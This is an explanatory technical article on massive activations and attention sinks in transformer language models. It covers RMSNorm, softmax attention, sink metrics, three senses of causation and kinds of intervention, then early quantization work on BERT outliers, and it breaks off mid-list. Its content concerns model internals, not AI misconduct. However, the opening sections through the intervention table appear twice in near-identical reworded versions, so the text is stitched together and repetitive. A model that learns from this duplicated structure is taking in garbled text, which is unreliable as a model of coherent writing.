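# Causal evidence linking massive activations and attention sinks in language models

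## Massive activations, attention sinks and what it means for one to cause the other

Massive activations and attention sinks are two irregularities in transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. As a transformer processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. In most models, a few of those numbers, at very few positions, are thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named them massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. The same positions, nearly always including the first, are also attention sinks, which means they receive far more attention (the weight a model gives one word when it updates another) than their meaning warrants. Both cause practical problems. Extreme values are hard to store in the low-precision formats that make models cheap to run, and a system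 that discards old text to save memory has to keep the sink positions to continue working.

Massive activations and attention sinks appear together so regularly that many researchers think one causes the other, but they disagree about which is the cause. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, attribute sinks to massive activations, as does *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026). Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that sinks lead to massive activations during training. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that named massive activations, conclude in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the two occur together largely as a by-product of the network's architecture. Much of this disagreement arises because the experiments answer different questions, and distinguishing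 those questions requires some detail about how the models work.

### The hidden state and RMSNorm

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with a vector, an ordered list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. This vector is the token's hidden state, and one coordinate of it is a channel. The network consists of a stack of layers. Each layer reads the hidden states, computes an update and adds it:

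$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is everything the layer computes. Because layers only add to the hidden state, it is a running total, also called the residual stream. If layer 2 adds a large number to a channel, that number stays there until a later layer adds one of similar size with the opposite sign. Inside each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, then a feed-forward block transforms each token separately, and both add their output to the stream. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, during which the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed.

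Before a block reads a hidden state, most current models rescale it with an operation called RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of channels and $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. (Models also multiply each channel by a learned constant, which one can fold into the weights that follow.) Take a hidden state with four channels, (3, 4, 0, 0). Its length is 5, and RMSNorm turns it into (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). Starting from (3000, 4000, 0, 0) gives exactly the same result. So the block that comes next receives the direction of the hidden state and nothing about its overall length, and a vector with one or two enormous channels comes out almost the same whatever its other channels hold.

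The standard arrangement, pre-norm, normalizes each block's input but not its output. It doesn't bound the running total, so channels can grow very large while every block still receives inputs of ordinary size.

### Queries, keys, values and the softmax

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. For each token $t$, a head multiplies the normalized hidden state $\tilde h_t$ by three learned matrices:

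$$q_t = W_Q \tilde h_t, \qquad k_t = W_K \tilde h_t, \qquad v_t = W_V \tilde h_t$$

These are the token's query, key and value. The query of one token and the key of another together set how strongly the first draws on the second, and the value is the material it draws. The head takes the dot product of the two and divides by the square root of the head's dimension, which gives a score called a logit, $z_{tj} = q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. The softmax function then turns the logits into shares, and the head's output is the average of the values weighted by those shares:

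$$a_{tj} = \frac{e^{z_{tj}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{z_{ti}}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j$$

These formulas leave out the rotation that many models apply to queries and keys, by an angle that depends on position. The sums stop at $t$ because the causal mask sets the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their shares zero. A language model needs this mask because it learns by predicting each next token, so it must not use later tokens.

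The shares $a_{tj}$ always add up to one, so a head must place its full unit of attention somewhere even if no earlier token is relevant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this constraint as a widely discussed explanation of sinks. A head with nothing useful to add, called a no-op head, can direct its attention to a token whose value vector is close to zero, which hardly changes the token being updated. The first token suits this role. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured its value vectors in LLaMA3-8B and found them much shorter than those of other tokens.

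Because the softmax exponentiates logits, modest gaps between them produce large differences in attention. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that many logits were negative once massive activations had appeared, while the keys of the tokens with massive activations produced slightly positive ones. If a token sees 100 keys, 99 with logit −5 and one with logit 1, the 99 keys contribute about 0.67 to the softmax denominator, since $e^{-5}$ is about 0.0067. The single key contributes $e^{1}$, about 2.72, and gets 2.72/3.39, or 80%, of the attention. Its share would fall to 1% if its logit dropped to −5 or if all the others rose to 1. An experiment can therefore remove a sink by lowering the sink's logit or by raising the logits of the other keys.

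### When an activation counts as massive

Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden state, counted over all tokens. They report these magnitudes for one hidden state in each of three models:

| Model | Largest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477.3 | 156.9 | 0.2 |
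| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 50.5 | 47.1 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,014.5 | 467.8 | 302.8 | 0.3 |

The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B is about 13,000 times the median. In the short sentences plotted, at most four of roughly 40,000 activations counted as massive. The massive activations occur in two fixed channels, 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. They appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and keep nearly the same size until layer 30, whatever the text.

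The cutoff is ambiguous in some models. In LLaMA2-7B, the fifth value, 156.9, passes the first test but is only about 785 times the median, which may or may not count as "around" 1,000. In LLaMA2-13B the count is clear, because the values drop from 781 straight to 51. Other researchers, including Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, instead track the length of a token's whole hidden state, since one huge channel dominates it. *Mind the Spike* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, notes that the relation between massive activations and sinks depends on how one identifies the massive activations.

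The older term "outlier feature" refers to a channel that has high values at a substantial fraction of all tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single value at a single token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these channels contained massive activations.

### Two measures of a sink

The common way to quantify a sink starts from the sink score, the average attention that the $T$ tokens of a text give to the first one in a given head:

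$$\alpha^{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} a^{\ell,h}_{t1}$$

where $\ell$ is the layer and $h$ the head. Some papers then average the score over heads. Gu and colleagues instead count the heads whose score exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, which gives the sink rate:

$$\mathrm{Sink}^{\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\left(\alpha^{\ell,h} > \varepsilon\right)$$

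for a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads each; $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They use $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on texts of 64 tokens. They concede that no principle picks out the best threshold, and chose this one because it is strict and fairly insensitive to text length. For comparison, a head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see would give the first token a score of about 0.07. On this measure 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B have a sink at the first token, 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in GPT2-XL.

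An intervention can change the average sink score a lot without changing the sink rate, or the reverse. Suppose ten heads each give the first token 0.90 of their attention, and an intervention lowers every one of them to 0.35. The average score falls by more than half, but the sink rate stays at 100% because every head is still above the 0.3 threshold. A second intervention that lowers all ten from 0.35 to 0.25 reduces the score by only 0.10 but takes the rate to zero. Something like the first case may occur in practice. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing one channel of the first token in LLaMA-3.2-1B lowers the average score from 0.89 to about 0.46. With that average, at least 23% of the heads must still be above 0.3, and all of them might be. Whether "the sink disappeared" can therefore depend on which measure is used.

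Su and colleagues' definition differs further, because it also requires a sink token to carry little information. A head may have good reason to concentrate on an informative token. They also describe a criterion that compares the total attention a token receives with the mean total over all tokens, using a threshold of, for example, 1,000 times the mean. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so the mean is always 1 and no total can exceed the number of tokens in the text. With that threshold, a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens could not contain a sink, and LLaMA3-8B would have none on the 64-token texts that yield a sink rate of 99%.

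Massive activations can occur without attention sinks, so the two need separate measurements. When Gu and colleagues fed models one token repeated over and over, the sink rate fell to zero in LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B. They prove that in models that encode position as these do, all the repeated tokens have identical hidden states, so every one of them carries massive activations and none has an advantage over the rest. GPT2-XL adds a learned vector for each position, which makes the hidden states of the repeated tokens differ, and its sink rate was still 62%.

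Two further terms describe what sinks do to a head's output. Sun, Chen and colleagues split the weighted average into a part from the sink tokens $C$ and a part from all the others:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \in C} a_{tj} v_j + \sum_{j \notin C} a_{tj} v_j$$

In LLaMA2-7B, the sum over $C$ was nearly the same vector for every token $t$, so it acts like a constant that the head adds regardless of the text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* calls this an implicit attention bias. An explicit attention bias supplies such a constant by design. Each head gets one extra learned key and one extra learned value that belong to no token, so it doesn't need to use a real token to produce the constant.

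### Three causal questions

"Massive activations cause attention sinks" can mean at least three things.

In one sense, massive activations cause attention sinks if removing the activations from a trained model also removes its sinks. To test this, an experimenter keeps the weights fixed, changes some activations partway through a forward pass, and lets the later layers run on the result. Observation alone cannot settle the question. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that the jump in activation size comes two layers before the jump in attention to the first token in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama, and never after it. That order is consistent with massive activations producing sinks, but equally consistent with an earlier computation producing both.

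A causal claim can also be about training, that is, about why the weights come to produce either phenomenon. A newly initialized network has neither. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw both emerge together around step 1,000 of 143,000 in the Pythia models, which have published training snapshots, so the order of appearance is again little help. Chen and colleagues propose that sinks come first in the causal chain and lead training to produce massive activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) adopts the same pathway.

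The remaining meaning of "cause" concerns whether either phenomenon can exist without the other in some transformer. If a model with different normalization has strong sinks and no massive activations, then sinks in general do not require massive activations, though they might still require them in LLaMA2-7B.

The three questions can have answers that look contradictory but are all correct. Suppose sinks form first in training, massive activations grow in response, and the key matrices $W_K$ then adapt to identify the first token by its huge channels. Zeroing those channels in the finished model would remove the sinks, even though the sinks formed first. A network redesigned so that it never grew the huge channels could still form sinks by learning to identify the first token from some other feature. This scenario is hypothetical but coherent, so a result on one question cannot refute a claim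 about another.

### What the causal mask rules out

One part of the problem needs no experiment. The first token of a text has nothing before it, so under the causal mask it can attend only to itself. Its softmax runs over a single logit, and the share is 1 whatever that logit is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out that its attention block then reduces to a fixed linear map,

$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde h_1) = \sum_{i} W_O^{(i)} W_V^{(i)} \tilde h_1$$

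where the sum runs over heads and $W_O^{(i)}$ is the matrix that carries head $i$'s output back into the residual stream. The feed-forward block looks at one token at a time anyway. So the first token's hidden state, at every layer, depends on the weights and on which token it is, and on nothing else. Cut the text off after its first token and the model computes the same numbers at that position, massive activations included.

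The attention that later tokens give to the first token therefore cannot change the first token's activations in the same forward pass. A sink at that position can contribute to a massive activation there only through training. The first token's activations can affect how much attention it receives within the pass, because its hidden state determines its key, which enters the attention logits of every later token.

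The route through training is a concrete one. Training runs the model on text, measures how badly it predicted each next token (the loss) and shifts every weight slightly so as to lower the loss. To find the right shifts it computes gradients, which give for each number in the network how much the loss would change if that number changed. This computation runs backwards through the layers, and the causal mask does not block it, because a change at the first token would alter the output at every later one. Chen and colleagues write the gradient $G_1$ at the first token's value vector in one head as

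$$G_1 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{t1}\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$. The attention shares that carry values forward also carry gradients back. If thousands of later tokens each give the first one most of their attention, it collects most of the gradient from each of them, and where these vectors point in similar directions they add up rather than cancel. Chen and colleagues call such a token a gradient sink.

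The argument shows only which influence is possible within a forward pass. It does not establish that massive activations make the first token attract attention, since some other feature of the hidden state could give that token's key its advantage. The argument is also weaker at other positions, such as a period in the middle of a text. Later tokens cannot affect the period, but the period attends to earlier tokens, and this attention can help build its massive activations. The argument fails in networks without a causal mask, such as the text model BERT and most image transformers, because every token can influence every other from one layer to the next.

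### Kinds of intervention

| Intervention | What the experimenter does | What the result can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Sets the massive values to 0 in a trained model | Whether that model's sinks depend on them |
| Mean replacement | Sets them to their average over many texts | Whether their variation from text to text matters |
| Deleting a layer's output | Skips the update that writes the massive values | Whether the sinks depend on that update as a whole |
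| Clamping channels | Holds one or a few channels at chosen values | Which channels matter, and at what size |
| Retraining with a changed design | Trains a new model with, say, different normalization | Whether either phenomenon can exist alone; with a suitable control, why training produces it |

Sun, Chen and colleagues tried both zeroing massive activations and replacing them with their mean, at the layer where they first appear. Zeroing ruined the model's predictions, while mean replacement left the predictions intact. Because the mean is also massive, replacing the original value with it leaves a massive activation in place. Mean replacement can therefore show that a constant works as well as the original values, but not whether sinks need massive activations.

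Deletion is blunter. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues remove the feed-forward contribution to the first token at a chosen layer, so that its hidden state becomes

$$h_1^{\ell+1} = h_1^{\ell} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h_1)$$

with the feed-forward term missing. That term holds a number for every channel, so the deletion takes out the few massive values together with thousands of ordinary ones. Clamping is narrower. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* the overwritten number is a modest one, 8.81 on average, in a channel that the feed-forward block reads just before it produces the massive values. Stepping that number through a range shows at what point the attention gives way, which an all-or-nothing deletion cannot.

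Chen and colleagues object that most edits of trained models change a hidden state's size and direction at once. RMSNorm discards the size before the attention computation, so if sinks vanish after an edit, only the change in direction reached the attention block, and the experiment has not shown that the large size itself mattered. I find this persuasive against loose readings of the zeroing and deletion results, but less so against the narrower claim that the sinks depend on the channels in question, because a massive value in those channels also fixes the direction.

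## Massive activations, attention sinks and what it means for one to cause the other

Massive activations and attention sinks are two irregularities in the internal computations of transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. While a transformer processes a text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. In most models, a few of those numbers, at very few positions, are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named them massive activations. The same positions, nearly always including the first, also receive far more attention (the weight a model gives one word when it updates another) than their meaning warrants, and researchers call them attention sinks. Both cause practical problems. Extreme values are hard to store in the low-precision formats that make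 models cheaper to run, and a system that discards old text to save memory must retain the sink positions to keep working.

Massive activations and attention sinks appear together so regularly that many researchers think one causes the other, but they disagree about which is the cause. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, attribute sinks to massive activations, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise treats sinks as a consequence. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that sinks lead to massive activations during training. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, conclude that the two occur together largely because of how the network is designed (this is not the group that named massive activations). Much of the disagreement arises because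 the experiments address different questions, and distinguishing those questions requires some background on how these models work.

### The hidden state and RMSNorm

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with a vector, an ordered list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. This vector is the token's hidden state, and one coordinate of it is a channel. The network consists of a stack of layers. Each layer reads the hidden states, computes an update and adds it:

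$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is everything the layer computes. Because layers only add, the hidden state is a running total, which is why researchers also call it the residual stream. If layer 2 adds a large number to a channel, that number stays there until a later layer adds one of similar size with the opposite sign. Inside each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, then a feed-forward block transforms each token separately, and both add their output to the stream. A forward pass runs the input through all the layers once, while the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed.

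Before a block reads a hidden state, most current models rescale it with an operation called RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of channels and $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. (Models also multiply each channel by a learned constant, which one can fold into the weights that follow.) Take a hidden state with four channels, (3, 4, 0, 0). Its length is 5, and RMSNorm turns it into (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). Starting from (3000, 4000, 0, 0) gives exactly the same result. So the block that comes next receives the direction of the hidden state and nothing about its overall length, and a vector with one or two enormous channels comes out almost the same whatever its other channels hold.

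The standard arrangement, pre-norm, normalizes each block's input but not its output. It doesn't bound the running total that the outputs are added to, so channels can grow very large while every block still receives inputs of ordinary size.

### Queries, keys, values and the softmax

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. For each token $t$, a head multiplies the normalized hidden state $\tilde h_t$ by three learned matrices:

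$$q_t = W_Q \tilde h_t, \qquad k_t = W_K \tilde h_t, \qquad v_t = W_V \tilde h_t$$

These are the token's query, key and value. The query of one token and the key of another together set how strongly the first draws on the second, and the value is the material it draws. The head takes the dot product of query and key and divides by the square root of the head's dimension, which gives a score called a logit, $z_{tj} = q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. The softmax function then turns the logits into shares, and the head's output is the average of the values weighted by those shares:

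$$a_{tj} = \frac{e^{z_{tj}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{z_{ti}}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j$$

These formulas leave out the step in which many models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The sums stop at $t$ because of the causal mask, which sets the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity and so makes their shares zero. The model needs this mask because it learns by predicting each next token and must not look ahead.

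The shares $a_{tj}$ always add up to one, so a head must place its full unit of attention somewhere even if no earlier token is relevant. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, describe this constraint as a widely discussed explanation of sinks. When a head has no useful update to make, it can direct its attention to a token whose value vector is close to zero, which leaves the token it updates almost unchanged. A head that does this is called a no-op head. The first token is a suitable target. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that its value vectors in LLaMA3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens.

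The exponential makes the softmax very sensitive to modest gaps between logits. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that many logits were negative once massive activations had appeared, while the keys of the tokens with massive activations produced slightly positive ones. Suppose a token attends to 100 keys, 99 with logit −5 and one with logit 1. The 99 keys contribute $99e^{-5}$, about 0.67, to the softmax denominator. The single key contributes $e^{1}$, about 2.72, and so receives 2.72/3.39, or 80%, of the attention. Its share would fall to 1% if its logit dropped to −5, or if its logit stayed at 1 and all the others rose to 1. An experiment can therefore remove a sink either by lowering the sink's logit or by raising those of the other keys.

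### When an activation counts as massive

Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden state, counted over all tokens. They report these magnitudes for one hidden state in each of three models:

| Model | Largest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477.3 | 156.9 | 0.2 |
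| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 50.5 | 47.1 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,014.5 | 467.8 | 302.8 | 0.3 |

The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B is about 13,000 times the median. In the short sentences plotted, at most four of roughly 40,000 activations were massive. The massive activations occur in two fixed channels, 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. Whatever the text, they appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly the same size until layer 30.

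The boundary between massive and ordinary activations is unclear in some models. In LLaMA2-7B, the fifth-largest value, 156.9, passes the first test but is only about 785 times the median, and whether that counts as "around" 1,000 is a matter of judgment. LLaMA2-13B is clearer because its values drop from 781 straight to 51. Other researchers, including Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, track the length of a token's whole hidden state instead, since one huge channel dominates it. *Mind the Spike* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, notes that the relation between massive activations and sinks depends on how one identifies the massive activations.

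A massive activation is a single number at a single token, whereas an outlier feature, an older term, is a channel with high values across many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which was a channel that carries massive activations.

### Two measures of a sink

The common way to quantify a sink starts from the sink score, the average attention that the $T$ tokens of a text give to the first one in a given head:

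$$\alpha^{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} a^{\ell,h}_{t1}$$

where $\ell$ is the layer and $h$ the head. Some papers then average the score over heads. Gu and colleagues instead count the heads whose score exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, which gives the sink rate:

$$\mathrm{Sink}^{\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\left(\alpha^{\ell,h} > \varepsilon\right)$$

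for a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads each; $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They use $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on texts of 64 tokens. They concede that no principle picks out the best threshold, and chose this one because it is strict and fairly insensitive to text length. For comparison, a head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see would give the first token a score of about 0.07. On this measure 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B have a sink at the first token, 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in GPT2-XL.

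The average sink score and the sink rate can give different results for the same experiment. Suppose ten heads each give the first token 0.90 of their attention, and an intervention lowers each to 0.35. The average score falls by more than half, but the sink rate stays at 100% because every head is still above the 0.3 threshold. If a milder intervention then lowers all ten from 0.35 to 0.25, the score changes little but the rate falls to zero. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), changing one channel of the first token in LLaMA-3.2-1B lowers the average score from 0.89 to about 0.46. With that average, at least 23% of the heads must still be above 0.3, and all of them might be. Whether "the sink disappeared" can therefore depend on which measure is used.

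Other definitions differ more. Su and colleagues require that a sink token also carry little information, since concentrating attention on an informative token may be useful. They also describe a criterion that counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives is more than some multiple of the mean over tokens, for example 1,000 times. Because each token's attention weights sum to 1, that mean is always 1, so no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could qualify. Under this criterion, the 64-token texts that yield a sink rate of 99% for LLaMA3-8B would yield no sinks.

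Sinks and massive activations need separate measurements because massive activations can occur without a sink. When Gu and colleagues fed models one token repeated over and over, the sink rate fell to zero in LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B. They prove that, with the type of position encoding these models use, all the repeated tokens have identical hidden states, so every one of them carries massive activations and none has an advantage over the rest. GPT2-XL adds a learned vector for each position, which makes the copies differ, and it kept a sink rate of 62%.

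Two further terms describe what sinks do to a head's output. Sun, Chen and colleagues split the weighted average into a part from the sink tokens $C$ and a part from all the others:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \in C} a_{tj} v_j + \sum_{j \notin C} a_{tj} v_j$$

In LLaMA2-7B, the sum over $C$ was nearly the same vector for every token $t$. It works like a constant that the head adds regardless of the text, and "Massive Activations in Large Language Models" calls it an implicit attention bias. An explicit attention bias gives each head one extra learned key and one extra learned value that belong to no token, so the head doesn't need a real token to add such a constant.

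### Three causal questions

"Massive activations cause attention sinks" can mean at least three things.

In one sense, massive activations cause attention sinks if removing the activations from a trained model also removes its sinks. To test this, an experimenter keeps the weights fixed, changes some activations partway through a forward pass, and lets the later layers run on the changed values. Observation alone cannot settle the question. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that the jump in activation size comes two layers before the jump in attention to the first token in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama, and never after it. That order fits equally well with massive activations producing sinks and with some earlier computation producing both.

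A causal claim can also be about why training leads the weights to produce either phenomenon. A newly initialized network has neither. In published training snapshots of the Pythia models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw both emerge together around step 1,000 of 143,000, so here too the order of appearance does little to show which causes the other. Chen and colleagues propose that sinks come first causally and that training develops massive activations in response. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) adopts the same explanation.

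The remaining meaning of "cause" concerns whether either phenomenon can exist without the other in some transformer architecture. If a model with different normalization has strong sinks and no massive activations, then massive activations are not necessary for sinks in general, though they might still be necessary in LLaMA2-7B.

Answers to the three questions can look contradictory and still all be right. Suppose training creates sinks first, massive activations grow in response, and the key matrices $W_K$ then adapt so that the huge channels mark the first token. Zeroing those channels in the finished model would remove the sinks, even though the sinks came first. A redesigned network that never grew the huge channels could still form sinks by using some other feature to identify the first token. This story is hypothetical but coherent, so a result on one question does not by itself refute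 a claim about another.

### What the causal mask rules out

One part of the problem needs no experiment. The first token of a text has nothing before it, so under the causal mask it can attend only to itself. Its softmax runs over a single logit, and the share is 1 whatever that logit is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out that its attention block then reduces to a fixed linear map,

$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde h_1) = \sum_{i} W_O^{(i)} W_V^{(i)} \tilde h_1$$

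where the sum runs over heads and $W_O^{(i)}$ is the matrix that carries head $i$'s output back into the residual stream. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time anyway. So the first token's hidden state, at every layer, depends on the weights and on which token it is, and on nothing else. Cut the text off after its first token and the model computes the same numbers at that position, massive activations included.

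The attention that later tokens pay to the first token therefore cannot change the first token's activations in the same forward pass, so a sink at that position can contribute to a massive activation there only through training. The first token's activations can affect that attention within the pass, because its hidden state determines its key, which enters the logits of every later token.

The route through training is a concrete one. Training runs the model on text, measures how badly it predicted each next token (the loss) and shifts every weight slightly so as to lower the loss. To find the right shifts it computes gradients, which give for each number in the network how much the loss would change if that number changed. This computation runs backwards through the layers, and the causal mask does not block it, because a change at the first token would alter the output at every later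 one. Chen and colleagues write the gradient $G_1$ at the first token's value vector in one head as

$$G_1 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{t1}\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$. The attention shares that carry values forward also carry gradients back. If thousands of later tokens each give the first one most of their attention, it collects most of the gradient from each of them, and where these vectors point in similar directions they add up rather than cancel. Chen and colleagues call such a token a gradient sink.

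This argument shows only which influence is possible within a forward pass. It does not establish that massive activations make the first token attract attention, since some other feature of the hidden state could give its key the advantage. The argument is also weaker for tokens after the first. Later tokens cannot affect a period in the middle of a text either, but the period attends to earlier tokens, and that attention can help build its massive activations. The argument fails in networks without a causal mask, such as the text model BERT and most image transformers, because every token can influence every other from one layer to the next.

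### Kinds of intervention

| Intervention | What the experimenter does | What the result can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Sets the massive values to 0 in a trained model | Whether that model's sinks depend on them |
| Mean replacement | Sets them to their average over many texts | Whether their variation from text to text matters |
| Deleting a layer's output | Skips the update that writes the massive values | Whether the sinks depend on that update as a whole |
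| Clamping channels | Holds one or a few channels at chosen values | Which channels matter, and at what size |
| Retraining with a changed design | Trains a new model with, say, different normalization | Whether either phenomenon can exist alone; with a suitable control, why training produces it |

Sun, Chen and colleagues used zeroing and mean replacement together at the layer where massive activations first appear. Zeroing the activations severely damaged the model's predictions, while replacing them with their mean left the predictions intact. Because that mean is itself massive, mean replacement does not remove the massive activations. It can show whether a constant value would work as well, but it cannot show whether sinks need massive activations.

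Deletion is blunter. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues remove the feed-forward contribution to the first token at a chosen layer, so that its hidden state becomes

$$h_1^{\ell+1} = h_1^{\ell} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h_1)$$

with the feed-forward term missing. That term holds a number for every channel, so the deletion takes out the few massive values together with thousands of ordinary ones. Clamping is narrower. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* the overwritten number is a modest one, 8.81 on average, in a channel that the feed-forward block reads just before it produces the massive values. Stepping that number through a range shows at what point the attention gives way, which an all-or-nothing deletion cannot.

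Chen and colleagues object that many edits of trained models change both the size and the direction of a hidden state. RMSNorm discards the size before the state reaches the attention block. If sinks vanish after an edit, attention received only the change in direction, so the experiment has not shown that size itself mattered. This objection weakens loose interpretations of zeroing and deletion experiments. It does less damage to the narrower claim that the sinks depend on the channels in question, because a massive value also determines the direction.

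Retraining a model with a new design, rather than intervening on a finished one, has a different weakness. The new design alters everything the network learns, so a sink that survives without massive activations may depend on a mechanism that LLaMA2-7B never uses. Retraining can also help explain why training produces massive activations, but only if the change is specific enough. Chen and colleagues therefore include a control that leaves the forward-pass formula unchanged and modifies only the gradients that flow back through the value vectors. If massive activations shrink in that model while its sinks remain, the modified gradients must have caused the difference.

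## Early explanations of extreme activations through idle attention heads (2021–2023)

Researchers first connected extreme activations with attention while trying to compress models through quantization, which stores a network's numbers in a coarse format, often 8-bit integers with only 256 possible values. If one activation is 700 and the rest lie between 0 and 1, 256 evenly spaced levels that reach 700 are about 2.7 apart, so the ordinary values all round to the same one or two levels. Levels that cover only the ordinary range reduce the 700 to about 1.

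In *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) found that converting BERT's activations to 8 bits lowered its average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, from 83.06 to 70.25, while converting only its weights did not lower the score. Most of the drop came from converting the hidden state just after the feed-forward block, where a few channels held extreme values. These values tended to occur at the separator, a special token that marks the end of each text segment. In one head of layer 11, most tokens attended to the separator, and a few entries of the query and key vectors determined this pattern.

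The authors concluded that, in the forward pass, outliers in the hidden state cause tokens to attend to the separator. They based this on a visualization of one head on one text and did not test whether changing an activation would change the attention. Their account of training was only a guess that the attention pattern helps prediction and that the outliers make it easier to produce. Two years later, the same three researchers gave a fuller account of training, in which attention leads to the activations.

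### Why an idle head would lead to extreme values

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, located the outliers in BERT-base, which has 768 channels. They counted any value more than six standard deviations from the mean as an outlier, a looser test than the one Sun, Chen and colleagues later used for massive activations. In the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11, over 97% of the outliers fell on separators, periods and commas, and all of them lay in seven channels. The channel with the most outliers was in the third block of 64 channels, so they examined the attention head matching that block. The head gave nearly all its attention to separators, periods and commas, whose value vectors were small, so it added almost nothing. The match between block and head is loose, because every head computes its queries, keys and values from all 768 channels.

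They found a similar pattern in a vision transformer, which treats an image as a grid of patches. Most outliers there fell on uninformative patches, for example in the background, and a head in the next layer concentrated on the same patches. From these observations they built an argument in four steps:

1. Because its attention must sum to one, a no-op head places it on common, uninformative tokens, for which training can make the value vectors small.
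2. To leave almost nothing for the other tokens, the softmax needs a wide gap between logits. An exact zero would need an infinite gap.
3. LayerNorm, an older relative of RMSNorm that also subtracts the mean, scales large values down before the next attention block reads them. The preceding feed-forward block must therefore write a very large value for a wide gap to survive.
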